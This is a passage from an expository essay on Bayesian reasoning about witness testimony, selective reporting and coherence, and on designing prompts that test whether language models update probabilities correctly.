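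An answer of 100% makes both logarithmic measures infinite. An experimenter can cap the answer, but the result then depends on the cap. In the last row, a cap of 99% gives a log-odds error of 0.85 and a cap of 99.9% gives 3.16. It is safer to use problems whose targets lie between about 5% and 95%, allow decimal answers, and report how many answers reached the cap.

### What counting changed answers misses

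In the example with the 80% prior, the model should keep its answer, because the witness's reliability of 0.70 is below 0.80, but its confidence should fall to 63%. A test that checks only whether the answer changed gives full marks both to a model that stays at 80% and to one that falls too far, to 51%. If the prior outweighed the witness in every problem, a model that never revised anything would score 100%.

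The hidden error can affect later answers. If a second, independent witness with r = 0.70 also says that the claim is false, the correct probability drops to 42% and the answer should change. A model that ignored the first witness but weighed the second correctly would assign the claim 63% and keep its original answer, which is now wrong.

Counting correct answers can also exaggerate an error. If the target is 51% and the model answers 49%, the answer falls on the wrong side of 50% and scores zero, although its mismatch is only 0.0004.

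### Separating the prior from the evidence

The mismatch shows how wrong an answer is but not why. Suppose a model answers 46% in the example where the target is 63%. It may have given the prior half its proper weight, since 0.5 × 1.39 − 0.85 = −0.15, which converts to 46%. Or it may have given the prior its full weight and the witness 1.8 times the proper weight, which also gives 46%.

A second problem tells these apart. If the same witness confirms the claim instead, the target is 90%. The model that halves the prior would answer 82%, which is too low, and the model that overweights the witness would answer 95%, which is too high. With many problems, an experimenter can estimate both weights by regression:

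log-odds of the answer = a + w₁ × prior log-odds + w₂ × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem requires w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and a = 0. A model that ignores witnesses has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The people who answered 80% in the cab problem behaved as if w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The constant a measures a general tendency to say "yes" or "no". The experimenter has to vary the prior and the strength of the evidence independently. If reliable witnesses always supported probable claims, the regression could not separate the two weights.

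### Prior weights in arithmetic

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the prior weight in more than ten million trials across twelve models and eight subject areas. Their main test used arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. They first recorded the probabilities the model assigned to various answers without help. They then showed it a wrong answer, such as 137, presented as a tool's output or a user's remark, and recorded the probabilities again. This gave the log-odds of each wrong answer relative to the correct one, before and after the report.

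They argue that the slope between the two should be 1. If a model at first finds 137 twice as probable as 138, its odds on 137 after a report of 137 should be twice its odds on 138 after a report of 138. The slope ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 in the nine models that took the arithmetic test. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user gave the answer and from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool did. Gemma 4 E4B's earlier probabilities had no influence after a tool's report.

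The benchmark of 1 relies on an assumption about how the source errs, which a prompt such as "my calculator showed 137" does not include. The likelihood ratio for a reported answer is r divided by the probability that the source would report that answer by mistake. If the source tends to make mistakes to which the model assigns high probability, a plausible wrong answer deserves less weight, just as "black" did from the witness who mistook navy for black. If the source's mistakes follow the model's own probabilities exactly, this lower weight cancels the answer's higher prior probability, and the correct slope is 0.

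A user who does sums in his head may well make the same slips as a language model, so a slope below 1 could be reasonable for him. A calculator is much less likely to share them, so its slope should be closer to 1 than the user's. In all nine models, the calculator's slope was further from 1. This comparison is stronger evidence of a real error than any single slope. A test could avoid the problem of shared slips by stating the source's reliability and adding that it picks its wrong answers at random from a given list. Stating the reliability would also allow researchers to estimate the evidence weight, which this design leaves unknown.

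Kawada and Kellis also found that models readily accept their own typical mistakes. Gemma 4 31B accepted a wrong answer 65% of the time when it was its own most common error, and 6% of the time for comparable wrong answers. Some difference is correct, because a report should be more convincing when its content was more probable beforehand.

### Consistency with the model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, take the likelihoods from the model instead of stating them. In one example, the text says that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen, and they record the probability the model gives to continuing with a preference for reading "social observers". They do the same for Shakespeare. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities is the update that Bayes' theorem requires. They compare this with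 the change in the model's log-odds between the two authors when the text mentions the preference first.

The tested models came from five families, had only been pretrained on text, and had up to about 15 billion parameters. Across 6,460 comparisons, the listed models updated in the required direction 64% to 76% of the time. The slope of actual against required updates was 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 is ideal. The correlation between actual and required updates rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with 15 billion parameters.

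This tests coherence, so a model could pass it while holding absurd views about what Austen's readers like. A model that gave every word the same probability would need no update and make none, so its error would be zero. Imran and colleagues therefore score the correlation instead of the error. But a model that made every update at half the required size would have a perfect correlation, so the slope is needed as well. With an exact target, a model that never updates no longer gets zero error automatically, since one that always answered 50% would be wrong whenever the target was anything else.

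The low slopes are hard to interpret. The probability of a phrase depends on many details of wording unrelated to the author. This adds noise to the required update, and the noise lowers the slope even if a model revises its beliefs correctly. The slope was lowest for the least probable evidence, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A likelihood ratio calculated from stated error rates doesn't have this noise.

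### Checking that the model accepted the stated prior

A wrong answer may mean that the model started from a different prior than the one in the prompt. The simplest check is to leave out the witness. A model told that 15% of the accidents involve Blue cabs should then answer 15%, and if it answers 30%, it has misread the prompt or used an assumption that isn't in it. Passing this check is weak evidence that the model will use the prior when the witness is included, because people given the cab problem stated the right prior without the witness but neglected it when they had his testimony.

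A second control adds a report that should change nothing, such as one from a source with r = 0.5. Irrelevant text is a less reliable control. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 evidence from a different science question, its stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%. They count this as a departure from Bayesian reasoning, but their prompt asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence", which, read literally, was a reason to give a lower number.

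Researchers can also test how a model uses a prior when the strength of the evidence is unknown. If the stated prior rises from 50% to 80% and everything else stays the same, the log-odds should rise by 1.39, however strong the evidence is. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied this principle to German texts written by either a person or an AI. The test has an exact target for the change but not for any single text, because nobody stated how often a text's features occur in each kind of writing. Six models with only the initial training on text shifted by less than the stated change in the prior, but after further training as assistants, most shifted by more. The assistant models that Kawada and Kellis tested gave too little weight to their own priors, so a prior weight measured with one kind of prior may not hold for the other.

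An experimenter can set the problem in an invented world, with made-up companies and places, to keep the model from using other knowledge. This also stops the model from judging a witness by the plausibility of what he says. In one of Jhang's items, about two college football players, the added information was that the players are all 10 years old. Given this as a fact, a Gemma 4 model lowered its probability for the statement in question from 80% to 0%. When the prompt began "Someone said that", the model raised it to 100%, apparently because it dismissed the speaker. This wording reduced the average movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

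Invented names can still carry associations, so it helps to run each problem a second time with the names swapped. If the right answer for Blue is 41% in the original problem, it should be 59% after swapping "Blue" and "Green". If the model instead answers 50% and 68%, both answers are too high by about 0.37 in log-odds, which suggests a bias toward the word "Blue" rather than an error in weighing the witness.

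## Which reports get passed on

Five witnesses answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 0.7, whichever answer is true, and their answers are conditionally independent. An advocate who wants people to believe "yes" hears all five and then quotes one who said "yes". If a listener's prior for "yes" was 50%, what probability should they give it now?

The formula for one witness gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and a posterior of 70%. That would be right if the advocate had chosen the witness before hearing any answers. Suppose instead that he quotes one supporting witness whenever there is one. He then has someone to quote unless all five say "no", which has probability 0.3^5 = 0.002 if the true answer is "yes" and 0.7^5 = 0.168 if it is "no". The likelihood ratio is therefore

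(1 − 0.3^5) / (1 − 0.7^5) = 0.998 / 0.832 = 1.20

and belief should rise only to 55%. The advocate would find a supporter 83% of the time even if the true answer were "no", so finding one is weak evidence.

The witnesses are as reliable as before and the quotation is accurate. Only the reporting rule has changed, and other rules give very different posteriors after the same quoted "yes":

| Reporting rule | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
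|---|---|---|
| A clerk picks one witness by lot and passes on the answer | 2.33 | 70% |
| The advocate quotes one supporter whenever there is one | 1.20 | 55% |
| The advocate quotes every supporter, and quotes only one | 0.08 | 7% |
| An opponent of the claim quotes a "yes" only if nobody said "no" | 69 | 99% |

In the third row the listener can infer that the other four witnesses said "no", and in the fourth that all five said "yes".

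The listener also needs to know how many witnesses the advocate could choose from. If he had two, his quotation should raise belief to 64%, and if he had ten, to 51%. Which witness he quotes can also matter. If the advocate goes down a list and quotes the first supporter he finds, a "yes" from the first witness should raise belief to the full 70%. A "yes" from the second leaves belief at 50%, because the first must have said "no", and a "yes" from the third lowers it to 30%.

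*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) analyses a sender who can run extra experiments in private and disclose only some of the results. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender ran. The paper defines the receiver's "naive belief" as the belief based only on the disclosed results, ignoring the sender's strategy. In the advocate's case, the naive belief is 70%.

### Monty Hall as testimony

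In the Monty Hall problem, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers the contestant door 2 instead. He is in effect a perfectly reliable witness who testifies that the car is not behind door 3. The standard answer is that door 2 now has a probability of 2/3, whereas someone who only crosses out door 3 would give each remaining door a probability of 1/2.

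The extra information comes from the host's reporting rule. He always opens a door with a goat, and never the contestant's door. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and the standard answer assumes that he chooses at random. His report that door 3 has a goat is therefore twice as probable if the car is behind door 2 as it is if the car is behind door 1.

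*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) discusses a variant by Rosenthal in which the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally knocks a door open. The contestant sees the same goat behind the same door, but the accident was equally likely to reveal it whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so an even chance is now the correct answer. Rosenthal suggested that people who rejected the standard answer may have had this version in mind.

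Many statements of the original puzzle don't specify how the host chooses when he could open either door 2 or door 3. If he opens door 3 with probability c in that case, then after he opens it, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 1/(1 + c). This is 50% if he always prefers door 3 and 100% if he opens it only when he must, so the question has no exact target unless c is given. However, *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) points out that a contestant who always switches wins two thirds of the time whatever the host prefers. An experimenter who leaves out c can therefore still ask how often switching wins over many games.

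Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested language models on a version of the Monty Hall problem in which switching is a mistake. Sheep replace the goats, and one of them belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden sheep" more than the car. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both have one, and the contestant sees the ordinary sheep. The host was certain to show that sheep if the contestant's door hides the golden one, but would have shown it only half the time if the door hides the car. The contestant therefore has the golden sheep with probability 2/3 and should stay.

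Several models answered "switch". This is a clear error because the prompt gives the host's rule in full. Avena and colleagues attribute it to the models recalling the famous puzzle. They tested eight leading commercial models, each with and without written reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook problems and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. The best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84% on the counterintuitive problems.

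### When silence is evidence

Suppose the advocate with five witnesses quotes nobody. He would have quoted a supporter if he had one, so all five must have said "no". The likelihood ratio is (0.3/0.7)^5 = 0.014, and belief should fall from 50% to 1.4%. His silence is much stronger evidence than a quotation, but he is silent only 8.5% of the time and quotes someone the other 91.5%. The posteriors after silence and after a quotation, weighted by these frequencies, average to the prior of 50%. Experimenters can use this average to check their targets.

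The inference from silence assumes that the advocate heard the witnesses. Suppose that half the time, whatever the truth, he cannot interview anyone and so says nothing. The probability of silence is then 0.501 if the answer is "yes" and 0.584 if it is "no", and belief should fall only to 46%. The posterior after a quotation remains 55%, because the missed interviews halve the probability of a quotation in both cases. A prompt that omits how often he misses the interviews can therefore have an exact target only when he quotes a witness.

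Economists have studied what happens when listeners reason this way and senders know it. Grossman and Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a sender who can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything. Senders with the best evidence show it, so listeners take silence as a sign of something worse. This gives senders with the next-best evidence a reason to speak, and so on down. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that this process can fail when listeners don't know how much evidence the sender has and he can't prove that he has none. This applies to the advocate who may have missed the interviews.

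### Coarsening at random

Crossing out door 3 means conditioning on the content of the host's report and ignoring how he came to make it. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, examine when this gives the right answer. For each state that is compatible with the report, Bayes' theorem gives

P(state | report) ∝ P(state) × P(report | state)

Conditioning on the content alone gives the correct posterior only if the last factor is the same for every compatible state, in which case it cancels. Statisticians call this requirement coarsening at random, because a report "coarsens" the truth into a set of possibilities.

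The theorem is about true reports, but it also covers fallible witnesses if the state includes what each witness said. "Witness 3 said yes" is then a true report about witness 3. The clerk who draws lots passes it on with probability 1/5 in every state where witness 3 said "yes". The advocate is certain to quote witness 3 if only witness 3 supports the claim, but does so with probability 1/5 if all five support it and he picks one at random. His rule violates the condition, so the one-witness formula fails.

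A puzzle about two children shows how the same words can satisfy the condition or violate it. A man has two children, at least one of whom is a boy. How likely is it that both are boys? If someone asked him whether he had at least one boy, he would say "yes" whether he had two boys, an older boy and a younger girl, or an older girl and a younger boy. The condition holds, and the answer is 1/3. If he instead chose one child at random and mentioned its sex, he would always say "boy" if he had two boys, but only half the time if he had a boy and a girl. This violates the condition, and the answer is 1/2. *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982), by Bar-Hillel and Falk, recommends modeling both the information and the procedure that produced it. Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that such puzzles arise from leaving this procedure out of the model.

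Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds for every prior and every reporting rule only if the possible reports never overlap. If the host must answer the question "Is the car behind door 3?", his possible answers don't overlap, and after a "no" the other two doors are equally likely. In the usual game, his two possible reports, "not door 2" and "not door 3", overlap because both are true if the car is behind door 1.

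With two overlapping reports, the condition can't hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. In the door example, the host must open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so the condition requires him to open it every time the car is behind door 1 too. But then he would open door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, and opening it would reveal where the car is.

With three possible reports there are a few more exceptions. One is a host who ignores the contestant's choice and tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two goats to reveal. If he opens door 3, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car. If the coin were biased, even odds would be wrong for at least one of the doors he might open.

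The condition is therefore unlikely to hold by accident, but an experimenter can easily arrange it by choosing a question without regard to the truth and always reporting the true answer. The clerk does this when he draws lots before passing on an answer.

A record of reports doesn't establish the rule that selected them. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that no set of report frequencies can by itself refute the condition. In a drug trial, for example, results from the patients who stay can't show whether those who dropped out fared differently. Similarly, a language model can't refute the condition if it is given a long log of a source's reports but never the truth. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update when the rule is unknown, but these require choosing how to handle the uncertainty, so they don't provide an exact target for a prompt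 that leaves that choice unspecified.

### Tests with incomplete records

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that 12 of 14 models accepted more than 65% of rumours when a selection of true posts suggested the rumours but did not establish them. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, ran a more controlled test, in which the completeness of a record determines how a model should respond when the record doesn't mention something.

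The main set contains 2,500 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the same question and list the same facts, none of which supports a "yes". For example, the question might be whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the titles come from the official index of the whole conference, the right answer is "no". If they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or the full index of the main track alone, the right answer is "unknown".

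| Model | Wrong "no" from an inadequate record | Wrong "unknown" from a complete record | Both prompts right | Both right, given the rule and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 43% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 23% | 71% |

With a plain prompt, Gemma did no better than random guessing, which would get both prompts right 25% of the time. When told to answer "unknown" if in doubt, the models gave fewer false "no" answers but missed more justified ones.

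The models did much better when the prompt stated how complete the record was. Given the rule and written reasoning, they got both prompts right in 95% to 100% of the pairs that contrasted a record described as complete with one described as partial. When only the kind of source implied how complete the record was, this fell to between 6% and 15%, mainly because the models treated partial sources as complete. Larger models may infer more from the kind of source than these small ones. But the gap suggests that a model may do poorly on an unstated reporting rule because it fails to infer the rule, even if it can apply it.

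Min and colleagues score only "no" and "unknown", so their test doesn't measure whether a model's belief moves by the right amount. Finding nothing in an incomplete record can still be evidence. If the prior probability that a matching paper exists is 20%, and a search would find an existing one half the time, an empty result should lower the probability to 11%. A model that stays at 20% and one that moves to 11% could both answer "unknown".

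### What a test prompt must state

A prompt sets an exact target only if it states what the source could have said, whether it had to speak, and who chose the reports and by what rule. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* handles the second point well in its two-urn test by telling the model that the reporter "speaks each round", which rules out selective silence. It does not tell the model how reliable the reporter is.

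The advocate's case makes a simple test with two prompts. The first gives the prior, the five witnesses' reliability and independence, and the advocate's rule, including his silence if nobody supports him. It then states that he quoted a "yes", and the target is 55%. The second replaces the advocate with the clerk who draws lots, and the target is 70%. A model that ignores the reporting rule will answer 70% to both. A test of silence works better with two witnesses than with five, because the target rises from 1.4% to 16%, avoiding the scoring problems near zero.

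The prompt should also state when a witness's report is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at noticing omissions from a text, but did substantially better when placeholders marked the gaps. Including a line such as "Witness 4: no report" lets testers distinguish a failure to notice that a report is missing from a failure to weigh its absence.

In 1986 Nathan criticised Bar-Hillel and Falk for applying mathematics to ambiguous puzzles, and wanted assurance beforehand that each had a unique solution. *How To Solve Probability Teasers* replies that problems in real life seldom come with such an assurance. An exact target requires a unique solution, but an experimenter can also leave out part of the rule on purpose to test whether the model detects the omission. If the prompt gives the advocate's rule but omits the number of witnesses, the right posterior could be anything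 from just above 50% to 70%, so an answer of 80% would still be wrong.

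## Several independent witnesses

Suppose that every report now gets through, and that three independent witnesses all say a claim is true. If E1, E2 and E3 are their reports, the probability of all three when the claim is true is

P(E1 | true) × P(E2 | true, E1) × P(E3 | true, E1, E2)

Given the truth, one report does not change the probability of another, so E1 and E2 drop out of the conditions and three separate probabilities remain. The same happens if the claim is false. Dividing one product by the other gives the likelihood ratio for all three reports, which is the product of their separate likelihood ratios (LR1, LR2 and LR3). On the log-odds scale the product becomes a sum:

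posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log LR1 + log LR2 + log LR3

A witness with r = 0.7 adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to the log-odds by supporting the claim and subtracts 0.85 by opposing it. If the prior is 10%, three supporting witnesses raise the log-odds from −2.20 to 0.34. The probability rises to 21% after the first witness, 38% after the second and 59% after the third.

Shuffling the witnesses in a prompt should not change a model's answer, because their log-odds can be added in any order. Averaging the witnesses' reliabilities gives the wrong answer, since three supporters with r = 0.7 raise an even prior to 93%, not 70%. Counting the witnesses on each side can also give the wrong answer. If two witnesses with r = 0.7 support a claim and one with r = 0.9 opposes it, the probability falls from 50% to 38%, because the supporters' combined log-odds (2 × 0.85) are smaller than the opponent's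 (2.20).

### Why only the margin counts

When all the witnesses have the same r, each opposing report cancels one supporting report, so only the margin between the two sides matters. In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List takes this result from a formula of Condorcet's. The posterior depends on the margin and each juror's competence, but not on the size of the jury or the majority's share of the vote. With r = 0.7 and a prior of 10%, votes of 3 to 0, 10 to 7 and 51 to 48 all give a posterior of 59%.

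The reports cancel only if witnesses are equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. In the medical test described earlier, a positive result triples the odds and a negative one divides them by seven, so one of each, if independent, would reduce the odds to three-sevenths of their original value.

| Reports for and against | Posterior, r = 0.7 | Posterior, medical test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 59% | 75% |
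| 4 to 1 | 59% | 56% |
| 10 to 7 | 59% | 0.8% |

A vote of 51 to 48 would be very surprising from witnesses who are right 70% of the time, since about 69 of the 99 should agree. But the 70% is a premise of the problem, so the answer is still 59%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 uses the same model to calculate how often the majority will be right. If each juror is right with probability r > 0.5, independently of the others, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the jury grows. At r = 0.7, it is 78% for three jurors, 84% for five and 92% for eleven. If r is below 0.5, larger juries do worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, such theorems form the technical core of arguments that democracies make good decisions. Real jurors hear the same evidence, so the independence condition is hard to meet.

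The theorem may seem to conflict with the rule about margins. A jury of 101 with r = 0.7 is right more than 99.99% of the time, yet if it votes 51 to 50, its verdict deserves no more trust than a single juror's. Both are correct, because such a jury almost never splits so evenly. For five jurors and an even prior, the figures are:

| Vote | How often it occurs | Probability that the majority is right |
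|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70% |

The theorem's 84% is the average of the last column, weighted by how often each vote occurs. The right answer therefore depends on how much detail the prompt gives about the vote. It is 84% if the prompt includes only the fact that most of the five jurors said "yes", but 70% if the prompt gives the vote as 3 to 2.

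The prior still matters. If the claim has a prior probability of 10%, learning that most of the five said yes raises its probability only to 36%, even though majorities of such juries are right 84% of the time. A model that answered 84% would be ignoring the prior, as people do when they answer 80% in the cab problem.

### When agreement adds nothing

Agreement among independent witnesses can make a claim very probable even when each witness is unreliable. C. I. Lewis imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He argued that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely", because a false witness could have told many other stories.

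Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely suspects. A witness names the culprit 1% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 999 innocent suspects at random. This witness is nearly always wrong, but is still ten times as likely to name the culprit as someone who picks from all 1,000 at random.

| Witnesses who name the same suspect | Posterior, witnesses right 1% of the time | Posterior, randomisers |
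|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 91% | 0.1% |

Four witnesses who name suspects at random are very unlikely to all name the same suspect, but this is equally unlikely whether he is guilty or innocent. Their agreement is therefore no evidence about his guilt.

Lewis's example became important to coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the dispute. Lewis held that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own. In 1985 Laurence BonJour replied that in the witness example "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", provided the witnesses are independent. BonJour needed this stronger claim because a coherentist who gives single beliefs some credibility accepts part of foundationalism,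 the rival view that justification starts from beliefs with support of their own.

Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that agreement between conditionally independent witnesses cannot raise belief if their individual reports have no weight, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gave a more general proof. A report with no weight of its own has a likelihood ratio of 1. If two such reports are conditionally independent, their joint likelihood ratio is 1 × 1 = 1, so their agreement does not change belief.

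One way to defend BonJour is to reinterpret "no credibility". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Roche that BonJour meant a report that makes the claim 50% probable, instead of one that leaves its probability unchanged. Such reports can corroborate each other. But if the claim started at 0.1%, a report that raises it to 50% is strong evidence, so this reading meets Lewis's requirement that each report have some credibility of its own.

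Huemer later withdrew his objection. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he argues that coherentists need not accept conditional independence. They need only assume that, once the first witness has asserted the claim, the second is more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false. The following table meets this condition.

| | Both assert it | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
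|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claim false | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each witness asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true, so one report alone does not change the odds. If both assert it, the odds double, and a 50% prior rises to 67%. But the prior also rises to 67% if neither asserts it. Huemer shows that under his condition joint silence always supports the claim, and he assumes that coherentists would not want this result.

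Huemer's second definition treats a report as weightless if it has no effect when the other witness fails to back it up. This avoids the problem with silence, but it gives single reports some weight again. Under this definition, the chance that a given witness asserts the claim and the other does not is the same whether the claim is true or false, but the chance that both assert it is higher if it is true. Adding these chances together shows that each witness is more likely to assert the claim if it is true, so one report should raise belief before anything is known about the other. Lewis was therefore right about the witness model, even under Huemer's second definition.

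Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, points to a more natural exception, in which the impossibility proofs do not apply because the witnesses also agree on incidental details. If two people accuse the same man and both mention his green shoes, their reports may be linked through the shoes as well as through his guilt. In that case, the reports are not independent given whether he is guilty.

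### Witnesses to different parts of one story

Witnesses often report different facts. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder case in which one witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but this means little if the witnesses have conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two inferred the rest. Independence here therefore also requires that no report depend on the facts that other witnesses describe.

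Let n witnesses each assert one claim, all with the same hit rate h and false-alarm rate f. If exactly i of the claims are false, then n − i witnesses have reported a truth and i have reported a falsehood. The probability of all the reports is

h^(n − i) × f^i = h^n × x^i, where x = f/h

Now let a0 be the prior probability that all the claims are true, a1 the prior probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Multiplying each of these by the probability of the reports and cancelling h^n gives Bovens and Hartmann's formula for the whole story:

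posterior = a0 / (a0 + a1 x + a2 x² + … + an x^n)

Each additional false claim requires another witness to have made a mistake, which adds another factor of x to the term. If all the witnesses assert the same claim, the middle terms vanish, and the formula gives the same answers as adding log-odds. If x = 1, the witnesses are randomisers and the posterior equals the prior, a0. If x = 0, they never assert a falsehood and the story is certain. How well the claims fit together makes no difference in either case.

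Bovens and Hartmann illustrate the formula with a search for a body in Tokyo, which the police have divided into 100 equally likely squares. One witness reports that the body is in squares 41 to 60, and another that it is in squares 51 to 70. Both are right if the body is in the ten squares where the areas overlap, so a0 = 0.10, a1 = 0.20 and a2 = 0.70. If the witnesses have r = 0.7, then x = 3/7 and the posterior probability that both are right is 32%.

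Suppose instead that the witnesses report squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61. The overlap is the same, but a1 is 0.02, and the posterior rises to 37%. The prior probability of the whole story and the witnesses' reliability have not changed, so the posterior is higher because the parts of the story fit together better.

Fit also makes the individual claims more probable. In the first version, the report of squares 41 to 60 would by itself raise the probability of that area from 20% to 37%, and the second witness's report raises it to 45%. A test prompt must therefore specify whether the question is about the probability of one claim or of the whole story. It must also state that the police asked each witness about a fixed set of squares. If witnesses could name any area they liked, the answer would depend on how they chose it.

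### Why no measure of coherence ranks every story correctly

The Tokyo example suggests a general rule that if two stories are equally surprising and come from equally reliable witnesses, we should believe the more coherent one. Applying this rule requires a measure of coherence. *The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005) discusses two. The first divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. The second, due to Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their individual probabilities. When several witnesses make the same accusation, the first measure always gives the maximum score of 1, while Shogenji's gives a higher score the less probable the accusation is.

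Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that no such measure can make the rule work. They compare two stories of three claims each, with these prior probabilities:

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Story B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

For x = 0.1, the posterior for story A is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.00055) = 61%

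The same calculation for both stories at other values of x gives:

| x | Reliability r of an equally accurate witness | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 61% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 42% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 17% | 15% |

Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so the main alternative to the whole story is that exactly one claim is false. This is less probable for B, so B's story ends up more probable than A's. With poor witnesses, two mistakes are quite likely, so the 70% chance that two of B's claims are false counts more heavily against its story, while most of A's alternatives would still require three mistakes.

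A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it ranks A and B the same way however reliable the witnesses are. But which story has the higher posterior depends on that reliability, and whichever story the measure ranks higher is less probable than the other at some level of reliability.

Olsson objects that A and B could be equally coherent on some measure, in which case the rule that more coherence means more probability would not apply to them. This objection works only if the rule is limited to stories that differ in coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bovens and Hartmann require a story that is *at least* as coherent to be at least as probable. Two equally coherent stories would then have to be equally probable at every level of reliability, and A and B are not.

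Even on Olsson's reading, the tie causes a problem. A story C with prior probabilities of 5%, 29%, 10% and 56% is slightly more probable than A for every x between 0 and 1. But C's ranking against B also reverses, at x = 3/17, so the measure must tie C with B as well. If A and C are both tied with B, they are tied with each other, and the measure doesn't reflect a difference that holds at every level of reliability.

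Another objection is to what Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed in their theorem, namely the witnesses' reliability and the prior probability of the whole story. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that other plausible conditions avoid the theorem. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* Huemer proposes also holding fixed the prior probability of each claim, and says the theorem can then no longer be proved.

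The reversal returns, however, when the stories have four claims:

| | All true | One false | Two false | Three false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story D | 4% | 8% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Story E | 4% | 0% | 56% | 0% | 40% |

If the false claims are equally likely to be any of the four, every claim in both stories has a prior of 32%. At x = 0.1 the posterior is 82% for D and 88% for E. At x = 0.5 it is 21% for D and 20% for E. The rule therefore still fails under Huemer's extra condition. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) likewise reports that the impossibility results still hold under the conditions proposed so far. It adds that stronger conditions could make the rule true, but only by making it trivial.

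Bovens and Hartmann give up the assumption that any two stories can be ranked. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* they compare how much the reports raise each story's probability with how much they would have raised it if all the story's claims had been equivalent. One story counts as more coherent only if it does better on this comparison at every level of reliability. The second Tokyo story is more coherent than the first by this standard, but A and B have no ranking. This is a reasonable account of coherence, but it offers no guidance in the difficult cases, where the order depends on the level of reliability.

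### Olsson's theorem

Olsson reaches a similar conclusion from the simplest case, in which two independent witnesses make the same claim. Each witness is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, and the listener knows only the probability that a witness is reliable. A randomiser makes the claim with a probability equal to the claim's prior probability. Schubert and Olsson give the example of a police line-up in which an unreliable witness picks at random from equally likely suspects.

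The table gives the posterior for two claims after both witnesses assert them.

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Claim with a prior of 10% | Claim with a prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 45% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

In the second row, the claim with the lower prior ends up with the higher posterior, because agreement on it is also stronger evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Since both witnesses say exactly the same thing, a measure of coherence can depend only on the claim's prior. If it scores the two claims differently, it ranks them wrongly in one of the rows. Olsson proves that this holds for every measure that distinguishes between priors in such cases. The theorem doesn't apply to the measure that gives all perfect agreement a score of 1, but that measure can't distinguish a posterior of 33% from one of 93%.

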